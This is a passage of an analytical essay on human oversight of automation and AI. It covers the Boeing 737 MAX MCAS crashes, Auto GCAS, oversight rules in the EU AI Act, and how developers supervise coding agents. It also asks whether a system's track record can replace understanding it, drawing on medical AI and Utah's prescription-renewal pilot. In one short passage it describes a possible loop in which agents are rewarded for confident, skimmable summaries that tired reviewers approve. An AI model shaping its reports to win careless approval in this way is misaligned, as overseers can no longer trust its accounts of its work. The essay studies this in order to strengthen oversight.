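### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing's solution included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Two 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, and the US National Transportation Safety Board took part in the investigations. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed an angle of attack above a set threshold. Pilots could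 reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. One faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

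In October 2018, this happened on two consecutive flights of the same Lion Air aircraft. On the earlier flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After several nose-down movements, the crew noticed that the aircraft was adjusting its own stabiliser. The captain disconnected the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand as they flew on to their destination.

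These pilots apparently did not know that MCAS existed, but they recognised a symptom and knew how to disconnect the motor. An operator can therefore sometimes take over safely without knowing how a system works, or even that it exists.

The next crew, on Lion Air flight 610, had the same fault. They used the switches on the control wheel to counter MCAS each time it pushed the nose down. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, during which MCAS could not act. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died. Knowing that MCAS acted only with the flaps retracted would have given the crew a strong reason to leave them extended. Operators may therefore need to know how part of a system works when that determines how to stop a failure.

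In November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive describing the effects of a faulty sensor. It told pilots to disconnect the stabiliser motor with the cutout switches and leave it disconnected. The following March, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 discussed the switches after MCAS, an automated system, had twice moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. Flight data suggest that they then used the switches, but the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before the crash, they appear to have reconnected the motor. MCAS acted again, and all 157 people on board died. Knowing which switches to use was not enough, because disconnecting the motor did not undo what MCAS had already done.

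Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement and correct it. To test their response, it moved the stabiliser in a simulator but left out the stall warning and conflicting instrument readings that a faulty sensor would also cause. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots. Boeing also had evidence from simulator tests in 2012 that some pilots might react slowly. One of its own pilots responded in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found six internal Boeing documents that mentioned the danger of a slow response, but no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

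Most 737 MAX pilots could not have prepared for MCAS. Boeing described it to Southwest Airlines in a 2014 presentation, but later asked for references to it to be removed from documents airlines received. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* reports that Indonesian investigators found nothing about MCAS in the flight manual or the crew's training.

In Boeing's defence, pilots already had a procedure for unwanted stabiliser movement, and the crew that landed safely used it. The other two crews show how hard it was to apply under pressure. Even well-informed pilots might have failed amid so many alarms, so the crashes should not be blamed on missing information alone. The system should not have depended on one sensor. Boeing said the redesigned MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a wrong reading, and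 would never move the stabiliser further than a pilot could counter with the control column. Boeing also updated its manuals and training, but the redesign left pilots with much less to diagnose in an emergency.

### Auto GCAS

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) also takes over an aircraft's controls without the pilot's approval. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how it saved an F-16 student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up at less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

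A pilot's knowledge of Auto GCAS matters while the pilot is conscious and can decide whether to leave the system on and whether to let a recovery continue. In a 2016 case study, Joseph Lyons and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on the system rarely interfering when there was no danger, its recovery manoeuvre resembling what a pilot would have done, and training that let pilots see for themselves that it was reliable. The F-16's display shows two arrowheads that move towards each other as a recovery approaches, and the pilot can override the recovery or switch the system off.

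These features probably helped, but the case study cannot separate their effects. Its subjects were also test pilots, who know far more about a new system than most operators do. A pilot who switches the system off has no protection if they then pass out, but the off switch could still save lives overall if pilots who know they have it are more willing to leave the system on.

The limit that Auto GCAS enforces is easy to state: the aircraft must not hit the ground. The harder question is when a recovery has to begin. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but it is no longer safe because it can't stop in time. If its speed is v and its brakes can slow it at a rate a, it is safe only while

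distance to the wall > v² / 2a

With good brakes, a car at that speed needs roughly 400 feet to stop. A monitor can calculate this distance continuously and brake at the last safe moment. Hobbs and colleagues call this method run time assurance. The monitor lets the main controller's commands through unless they would lead to a dangerous state, in which case a simpler backup takes over. The main controller can be a person or a neural network that nobody understands.

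The engineers still have to understand the backup and the physical system around it. If the monitor is designed for a dry road and the road is icy, braking will start too late. Hobbs and colleagues note that safety guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from the model behind them. Operators therefore need to know which dangers the monitor covers and what conditions it is designed for, but not how the main controller selects its actions.

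### Legal duties

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that provides a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisations that deploy it to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the arrangements for human oversight.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its relevant capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Neither article requires a hospital's staff to understand every calculation in the software. How transparent it must be depends on what they have to do with it.

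The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Training must cover what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Similar rules for MCAS would almost certainly have kept Boeing from leaving it out of pilots' manuals.

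These rules require developers and organisations to make it possible for overseers to understand a system, but they cannot ensure that overseers will use that understanding when it is needed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a task can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator's skill fades because they rarely do the task by hand. They also lose track of what the process is doing, because people are poor at watching for long periods when almost nothing happens. When the machine fails, the situation is probably unusual,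 and the operator needs more skill than before. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person supervising an agent has to follow its plan, tool calls and written reasoning, which appear faster than anyone can read them. The supervisor also has to approve many requests and may eventually stop paying attention to them. They also get less practice at the work itself, which makes them less able to recognise mistakes.

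Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train agents on user approval, treating it as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training will reward the agent for producing more of them. Those summaries make careless approval more likely, which makes the next round of training data even less reliable. Mitchell and colleagues base this argument on incentives and do not report a case in which the whole loop has occurred.

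The evidence for loss of skill is stronger in some fields than in others. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found growths that can become cancer in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but the result does not show that the writers lost any skill, and writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent.

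Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. That argument has some force, but it applies less to tasks where the agent's work stays the same from month to month.

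### The shortcuts developers take

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them very experienced programmers, about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that oversight began before the agent did anything. Some developers wrote standing instructions or listed actions the agent must never take. Many also planned the work with the agent and divided it into small pieces. Developers rarely watched the agent work and relied mostly on reviewing the result.

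In these reviews, they used four shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the code.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They glanced over the agent's changes and summaries for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

Each shortcut depends on an assumption about the agent's error boundary. Reviewing the plan is enough only if the agent makes its errors in planning, not in carrying the plan out. Relying on tests is enough only if the tests cover the agent's mistakes. One developer argued that people could ignore the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. Skimming the work catches only obvious errors.

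The last shortcut is the hardest to defend because it leads people to trust the agent most where they are least able to learn its limits. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought it looked legitimate, but said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." In Marvin's game, the computer alerted workers when they had accepted a wrong answer, but a developer who can't recognise a mistake gets no such feedback until something breaks.

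Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody has time to check everything. Their study shows that these habits exist, but not how many errors they let through. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when participants gave agents fairly small tasks. Agents now often complete work that would take a skilled person a day or more, so watching every step is less practical and a final review has much more to cover.

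Some of the developers' accounts also support Bainbridge's argument. One developer spent a long time trying to make a small change, such as a different font size, because they had not written the code and did not understand it. Others had to review everything again each time the agent fixed a mistake, since the agent might have changed something else. Both problems come from lost familiarity with the work, which can happen long before a programmer loses any general skill.

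### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI to keep the skill they need to judge it. They also propose breaks, rotating staff between tasks, and assigning oversight to someone who doesn't benefit when the work is approved. For agents, they suggest grouping related changes into one review and leaving routine checks to software, so that people can focus on decisions that need judgement.

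Another proposal is to have people record their own answer before they see the machine's. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures, which force people to think before accepting an AI's advice, reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. A company that chooses its design by user satisfaction might therefore remove the most effective protection.

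Organisations can also measure oversight directly by planting known errors in a system's output. This estimates the share of errors a supervisor catches, which an operator needs to know to decide whether supervision is worthwhile. If a supervisor catches 13 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 65%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 40% to 85%. A more precise estimate needs many more planted errors, and each takes up the supervisor's time. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, or the supervisor may learn to tell them apart.

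Other warning signs are easier to collect. If reviewers approve the same share of an agent's work in half the time, they may have stopped reading it, although they may also have become more skilled or the agent may have improved. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may change how they work to score well. They present their list as a collection of ideas from several fields and do not test whether the combination keeps people capable of supervising an agent.

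*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) recommends doing much of the work of human oversight before the agent starts. In its example, an agent handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of using the agent, and a monthly review would come too late to stop it from disclosing something confidential. Instead, the head would set rules, values and conditions for referring messages back, then inspect the records and revise the rules. For instance, the agent might schedule meetings freely but refer any message from a journalist to the head.

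This fits what some developers already do, but it has the same weakness. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent. Baum and colleagues recognise that an agenda can fail because the person specified it badly, the system mistranslated it or did not comply, or nobody inspected the results properly. Removing an agent's permission to delete files gives the user a limit they can rely on without learning the agent's habits, whereas a written instruction not to delete files depends on the agent obeying it.

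### Whether an agent's limits can be learned

General-purpose agents have most of the features that made Marvin hard to learn. Their tasks vary widely, and an agent may fail at a task it completed the day before. Some failures follow patterns, and developers in Dhanorkar's study had noticed a few. One reported that an agent began to do random things after 30 minutes to an hour, when it had accumulated too much context. Another had a sense of what the agent nearly always got right. This knowledge is valuable, but it concerns particular agents in 2025. A user who relied on it with a later model might restart sessions unnecessarily and miss newer kinds of failure.

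As an agent improves, its remaining limits also become harder to learn from experience. If an agent fails at one task in ten, a person who gives it five tasks a day will see about 30 failures in 60 working days. If it fails at one task in 100, they will see about three, which is too few to reveal a pattern. If the developer then replaces the model, the person has to start learning its limits again. The better agent is still preferable for most purposes, but its user will know less about when to doubt it.

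Users can learn some of an agent's limits from its developer instead of from their own failures. The developer can test the agent on thousands of tasks, publish where it fails, and report which tasks a new version has started to get wrong. An organisation can also keep one version for a narrow job, such as updating a single kind of document, long enough for staff to learn how it behaves. Staff then have fewer features to consider and the agent's limits stay fixed, but the organisation misses improvements in newer models.

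For open-ended work, limits that people impose from outside are the most likely to stay stable. An agent that can write only to a copy of a database cannot damage the original, whichever model runs it, as long as the restriction holds. The user still can't predict whether the agent's changes will be right, but they know what the changes can affect and how to discard them.

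## Whether a proven record can replace understanding

Restrictions limit the damage a system can do, but they give an operator no reason to believe its answers. If nobody can follow how the system works, the most obvious reason to believe it is that its earlier answers were right. Some philosophers and computer scientists think a good enough record is all an operator needs. If they are right, transparency is useful but not a precondition for handing over control.

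### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that a proven record can replace understanding in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. According to Hatherley and colleagues, who dispute much of his argument, London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor can explain it. On this view, a hospital that chose a less accurate AI system because doctors could understand it would put patients at risk, and would have to show what they gained in return.

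Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed they were wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually had good reasons to expect each one to work. Structural engineers can rely on theory because they know in detail what keeps a bridge up. Medical theory is much less complete, so a good trial is often better evidence that a treatment works than the theory behind it.

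A randomised trial can show that a treatment works without explaining how, because chance decides who receives it. Other differences between the groups tend to even out, so a large difference in results probably comes from the treatment. Many tests of AI systems are weaker because they only compare a system's outputs with recorded answers. The pneumonia networks looked so good because they were tested this way. London argues that the networks predicted deaths under the usual care, and nobody had tested them for deciding whom to send home. Regulators should therefore approve a system only for the exact task that tests have shown it can do, and developers should compare it with existing care in a trial.

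Such a rule would have kept the networks out of use. But a trial that followed their advice would have revealed the fault only after asthma patients had gone home and some had died, whereas the doctors who read the asthma rule found the fault without harming anyone. Even where a record could replace understanding, collecting it can lead to deaths.

### Reliability from outside the algorithm

The philosophical basis for relying on a record is reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. On this view, a reliable process is enough to justify a belief, so someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing that a bus is coming while knowing nothing about the retina. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the idea to medical AI. They argued that doctors can be justified in believing a reliable algorithm's results without understanding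 how it works, but that this alone does not justify acting on them.

People need evidence to know that an algorithm is reliable. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) describes three kinds of "reliability indicator" and applies them to BenevolentAI, a system that searched existing drugs for possible COVID-19 treatments. In early 2020, researchers used it to identify baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug.

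| Kind of indicator | What it includes | In the case of BenevolentAI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Low error rates, checks against real data, methods with a good history | Its search method had worked well on similar problems |
| Scientific practice | Expert knowledge, and a basis in accepted concepts and theories | It used research papers and known links between diseases, genes and drugs |
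| Social assessment | Debate, replication and further testing by other researchers | Critics warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and its supporters accepted limits on its use |

Large randomised trials later found that baricitinib reduced deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19.

Durán's standard requires more than a good score. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate convicted or wanted people from everyone else, and reported an AUC of 0.954. Durán denies that this result justifies believing that anyone the network flags is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network didn't draw on any accepted knowledge about them.

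These indicators may still require some transparency. To judge whether a program has a sound scientific basis, an outsider has to know a good deal about what its developers built into it. BenevolentAI also showed users the biological links that led to baricitinib, so they could examine the reasons for choosing the drug as well as the program's record. Durán imagines a version without any of this, which would only name the drug. Durán writes that researchers should not believe that version until they have compared its answer with what they know about the disease and run clinical trials.

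Reliabilism also faces what philosophers call the generality problem. Every process fits many descriptions, and it may be reliable under some but not others. A program might be right 98% of the time on mammograms in general, 99% on those from new scanners and 85% on those from old ones. If a radiologist asks whether to believe its reading of one woman's scan, both the overall figure and the figure for her type of scanner apply. The second is probably more relevant, but to choose it, someone has to know that the type of scanner affects accuracy.

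Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Hospitals in South Korea and Denmark found that only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched their own doctors' judgment. American results could not establish whether Watson was reliable at those hospitals, although the mismatch does not show whether Watson or the doctors were right.

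### Testing a black box

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes a stronger claim: interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while being able to run a system at will is both. Like Jacovi and colleagues, Shen treats trust as trust in a particular contract. The operator has to estimate

P(the system keeps the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

Shen distinguishes four levels of access. At level 0, people do not know the system exists. At level 1, they know about it but can run it only to a limited extent. At level 2, they can run it on any input, and at level 3 they can also see how it works.

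Level 2 is arguably enough when a contract concerns what a system does, because a tester who can run the system on any input can measure whether it keeps the contract. Level 3 adds an understanding of how the system works, which this measurement does not require. Shen's argument that people need level 2 relies on experience with complicated programs. Programmers still test code they have read carefully, and nobody can work out what some programs will do without running them.

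Shen accepts that people can sometimes judge a simple system from its workings alone, so the paper's title is stronger than its argument. The claim that level 2 is sufficient also holds only in principle. A system with 30 yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion possible combinations, and a mammogram has millions of pixels, so a tester has to choose which inputs to try.

If the tester has plenty of cases like those the system will face, they can measure its success rate directly. Otherwise they have to infer it from other cases. Shen warns against a common mistake in this inference, which developers of early medical models made when they tested a model on one hospital's data and concluded that it would work at another.

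Knowing how a system works can be most useful when people have to make such an inference. In an example Shen gives, researchers found that an image model used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. Anyone who knows this can predict that the model will detect sauce in a picture of a clean spoon. A tester who can't see inside the model could find the same fault, but would first have to think of testing it on clean spoons. Shen acknowledges that interpretability can let people use less data and can help when they have not fully specified the contract.

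### Readable models with an equal record

A different reply is that operators seldom need to accept an opaque system, because a readable one could do just as well. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and the company keeps its formula secret. Rudin describes a machine-learned model that does as well on data from a Florida county and predicts an arrest within two years if a person meets any of these conditions:

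- is male and aged 18 to 20
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences
- has more than three earlier offences

Both models are right only about two-thirds of the time, so they may tie partly because crime is hard to predict. But the simple model has other advantages, such as having fewer entries to get wrong. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, a 130-entry form has a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Researchers who tested COMPAS on carefully cleaned data would therefore overestimate how well it works in court.

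Rudin also thinks that comparing finished models on a fixed dataset underrates the readable ones. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came when the team read its models, noticed problems in the records and corrected them.

Rudin considers a law that would forbid deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one existed. A milder version would only require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Neither makes transparency a strict precondition, since both would allow an opaque model that was clearly more accurate. Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes task that needed an opaque model.

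The evidence for this is strongest for data in tables. In 2024, Rudin and colleagues published a more readable version of Mirai, a neural network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammogram. Its AUC for predicting cancer within a year was 0.79, compared with 0.84 for the original. Some hospitals might accept that loss. For open-ended work such as coding, no readable system performs nearly as well as a large language model.

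### From accuracy to benefit

Hatherley and colleagues dispute another step in the argument that a proven record can replace understanding. A system that is more accurate than doctors may still not leave patients better off, because that depends on whether doctors use the system, how they interpret its output, and whether patients then get the treatment they need. They argue that a less accurate but interpretable system could therefore do patients more good, although they do not reject opaque systems outright.

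Google's experience in Thailand shows how far a system's performance in use can fall short of its test results. In 2018 and 2019, researchers studied 11 clinics using a Google system to detect diabetic eye disease. The system had been very accurate in earlier tests. In the clinics, nurses often had to take photographs in poorly darkened rooms, and the system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Some patients then had to travel to another clinic, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong.

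This objection is a good argument against relying on laboratory accuracy, but not yet one for transparency. The nurses needed darker rooms and better cameras, and an explanation of the network would not have provided either. A defender of records can answer that people should measure benefit instead of accuracy. The objection supports transparency only if opacity itself reduces the benefit, for example because doctors ignore advice they cannot understand.

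### Four systems and their records

In practice, organisations have relied on records to very different degrees. The table compares four systems.

| System | What researchers or officials measured | What people handed over | What people kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening in the MASAI trial | Cancers found at screening and cancers that appeared later | The choice between one and two radiologists | The reading of every scan |
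| Autonomous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease | Agreement with specialists' grading | The diagnosis and the decision to refer | Further examination and treatment |
| Google DeepMind's hurricane model | Errors in forecasts of path and strength | No final decision, though the model influences forecasters | The official forecast and warnings |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | Agreement with doctors, complaints and reported harm | Routine renewals, in planned stages | New prescriptions, changes in treatment and difficult cases |

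MASAI is a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with the software reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers than ordinary double reading.

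Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers does not by itself show that screening has improved. The trial therefore mainly measured interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to the two methods.

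There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they did. But the range includes 1, which would mean no difference, so AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12% is too strong.

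Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while 98.5% of healthy women in both groups correctly got a normal result. There were 82 interval cancers, those found between screening rounds, in the AI group and 93 in the other. These figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next round, and some might never have caused symptoms. Longer follow-up is needed to tell how many women benefited.

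The trial is strong evidence for using this software to decide how many radiologists read a scan, but much weaker evidence for letting it clear scans that no radiologist has read, because a radiologist looked at every scan. The same limitation applies to Vara's PRAIM study.

The software for diabetic eye disease took over more of the decision. In 2018, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published a trial of IDx-DR at ten US primary care sites. Staff photographed patients' eyes, and the software decided whether they had more than mild diabetic retinopathy, with no specialist checking the result. Experts at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Among 819 patients, the software correctly identified 87.2% of those with more than mild retinopathy and 90.7% of those without it. Both figures exceeded targets the researchers had agreed in advance, and the US Food and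 Drug Administration authorised the software in April 2018.

Suppose a clinic uses the system on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The system will refer about 87 of these and miss 13, and it will also refer about 84 people who do not have the disease. An eye specialist can correct the unnecessary referrals, but nobody is likely to correct the 13 misses before the next test, normally a year later. The clinic has therefore given up control mainly over the missed cases.

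The trial measured accuracy, not whether patients kept their sight. A small 2024 trial came closer to measuring benefit. It randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an immediate test with autonomous AI or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. The main advantage for the AI group was that more of them were tested. All of them had an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the others.

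The people who assessed IDx-DR also had some understanding of how it worked. It uses separate detectors for signs that eye doctors recognise, such as small haemorrhages, so they knew it was designed to detect the right kind of damage.

Hurricane forecasters have an excellent record for judging a model, because they learn within days whether each forecast was right. In *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the news agency AFP reported that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools, but its forecasters still write the official forecast and can overrule the model.

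Overruling the model may not make forecasts more accurate. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, up to 6 September, the model had predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. These figures cover only part of one season, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to share errors, so there were fewer independent tests than forecasts.

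Forecasters also have aims that the accuracy figures leave out. For example, they try not to shift the forecast path back and forth every six hours, because people deciding whether to evacuate may stop paying attention. Someone also has to decide when to issue a warning, which depends on both the most likely path and the harm a surprise would do. A good record on paths is a reason to give the model's path forecasts more weight, but it does not show that the model would make those decisions well.

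### Utah's staged handover

Utah has tried to make an automated system's control depend on its record from the start. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using an AI chatbot there to renew prescriptions, under an agreement that temporarily waived some state rules. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label or bottle, and answer questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. If the answers raise no concerns, the system can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot prescribe controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

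The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes a plan to reduce doctors' review of prescription renewals in three phases. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after it goes out. In phase three, doctors check only a random sample. The company can move to the next phase only after it has shown that the current one is safe.

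Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts the later random sample at about 10%. One passage in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) mentions only the first 250 patients, which would be a much shorter test than 250 requests for every group.

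The number of renewals doctors review limits what the record can show. If they found no harmful renewal among the first 250 in a group, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 without one, it could be as high as 0.24%, or 24 in every 10,000. In phase three, a harmful error rate of one in 1,000 would mean about ten errors in 10,000 renewals. A 10% sample would probably include only one of them, and the reviewing doctor would still have to recognise it.

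The company reports that its chatbot agrees with doctors 97% of the time and that there have been no adverse events. Agreement is an imperfect measure because it treats the doctor as right. If a doctor and the chatbot both renew a drug that the patient should have stopped taking, the case counts as a success. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) raised a similar worry that people who keep renewing medicines without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Comparing single renewals with doctors' decisions would not reveal this.

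The draft agreement partly addresses the problem by requiring separate agreement rates for approvals and refusals. A wrong refusal may delay treatment, whereas a wrong approval can directly harm the patient, and a single rate would combine the two errors. Doctronic's proposal also cites 500 urgent-care consultations in which its treatment plans matched those of clinicians 99.2% of the time. That is a good result, but those patients had new complaints, so the task was different.

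In the board's letter, 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the programme. The state refused, mainly because doctors were still approving every renewal. That reason is a fair defence of phase one, but it does not show that phase three will be safe. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system.

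In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, though the company expected to move to full automation soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Nonalgorithmic cites state data showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. If only completed renewals counted towards the total, the AI would add at most 67 a month. Even if all of them were for one group of medicines, reaching 1,250 would take more than 18 months, and the agreement lasts 12.

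By October, Utah also had pilots with several other companies (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Doctronic's results cannot establish that those companies' systems are safe, although the state may learn from the results how to run a pilot.

### Rare disasters

A record provides the least evidence about events that almost never happen. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Supporting that rate with a record alone would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

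Engineers therefore have to use other evidence, such as tests of individual parts and analysis of what happens when a part fails. The Boeing 737 MAX carried passengers for about 17 months before its first crash, with little sign of the danger in its record. An engineer who knew that MCAS relied on a single sensor could have seen the danger from the design.

Near misses occur more often than disasters, so they can add to a record, but only if someone recognises them as near misses. A false sensor reading that a crew corrects in a few seconds looks harmless unless people understand what would have happened if the crew had been slower.

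### New conditions and new versions

Conditions can change the value of a record even if the system stays the same. Suppose software is right on 98% of easy scans and 80% of hard ones. At a hospital where 10% of scans are hard, its accuracy is

0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 80% = 96.2%

At another hospital, where 40% of scans are hard, the same software will be right only 90.8% of the time. The second hospital could have predicted this from separate results for easy and hard scans, but not from the overall figure. People can therefore use a record from one place in another if they know which differences matter. Rudin cites a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine. A hospital that did not know this would have had no reason to ask for separate results for each type of machine.

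Updates raise a similar problem. The first women entered the MASAI trial in April 2021, and the final results appeared in January 2026. A company that updated its software every year would have replaced the tested version several times by then. Developers of language models often replace them within months.

A company can run a new version of mammography software on stored scans whose outcomes it already knows, and compare the answers with the old version's. This is much faster than another trial, although it leaves out how radiologists respond to the new version. An AI agent is harder to test this way because once the new version takes a different step, such as sending a different email, the old record doesn't include the reply that email would have received.

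The same difficulty limits the comparison with aspirin. Doctors' experience with the drug built up over decades because the compound stayed the same.

### Systems that can recognise a test

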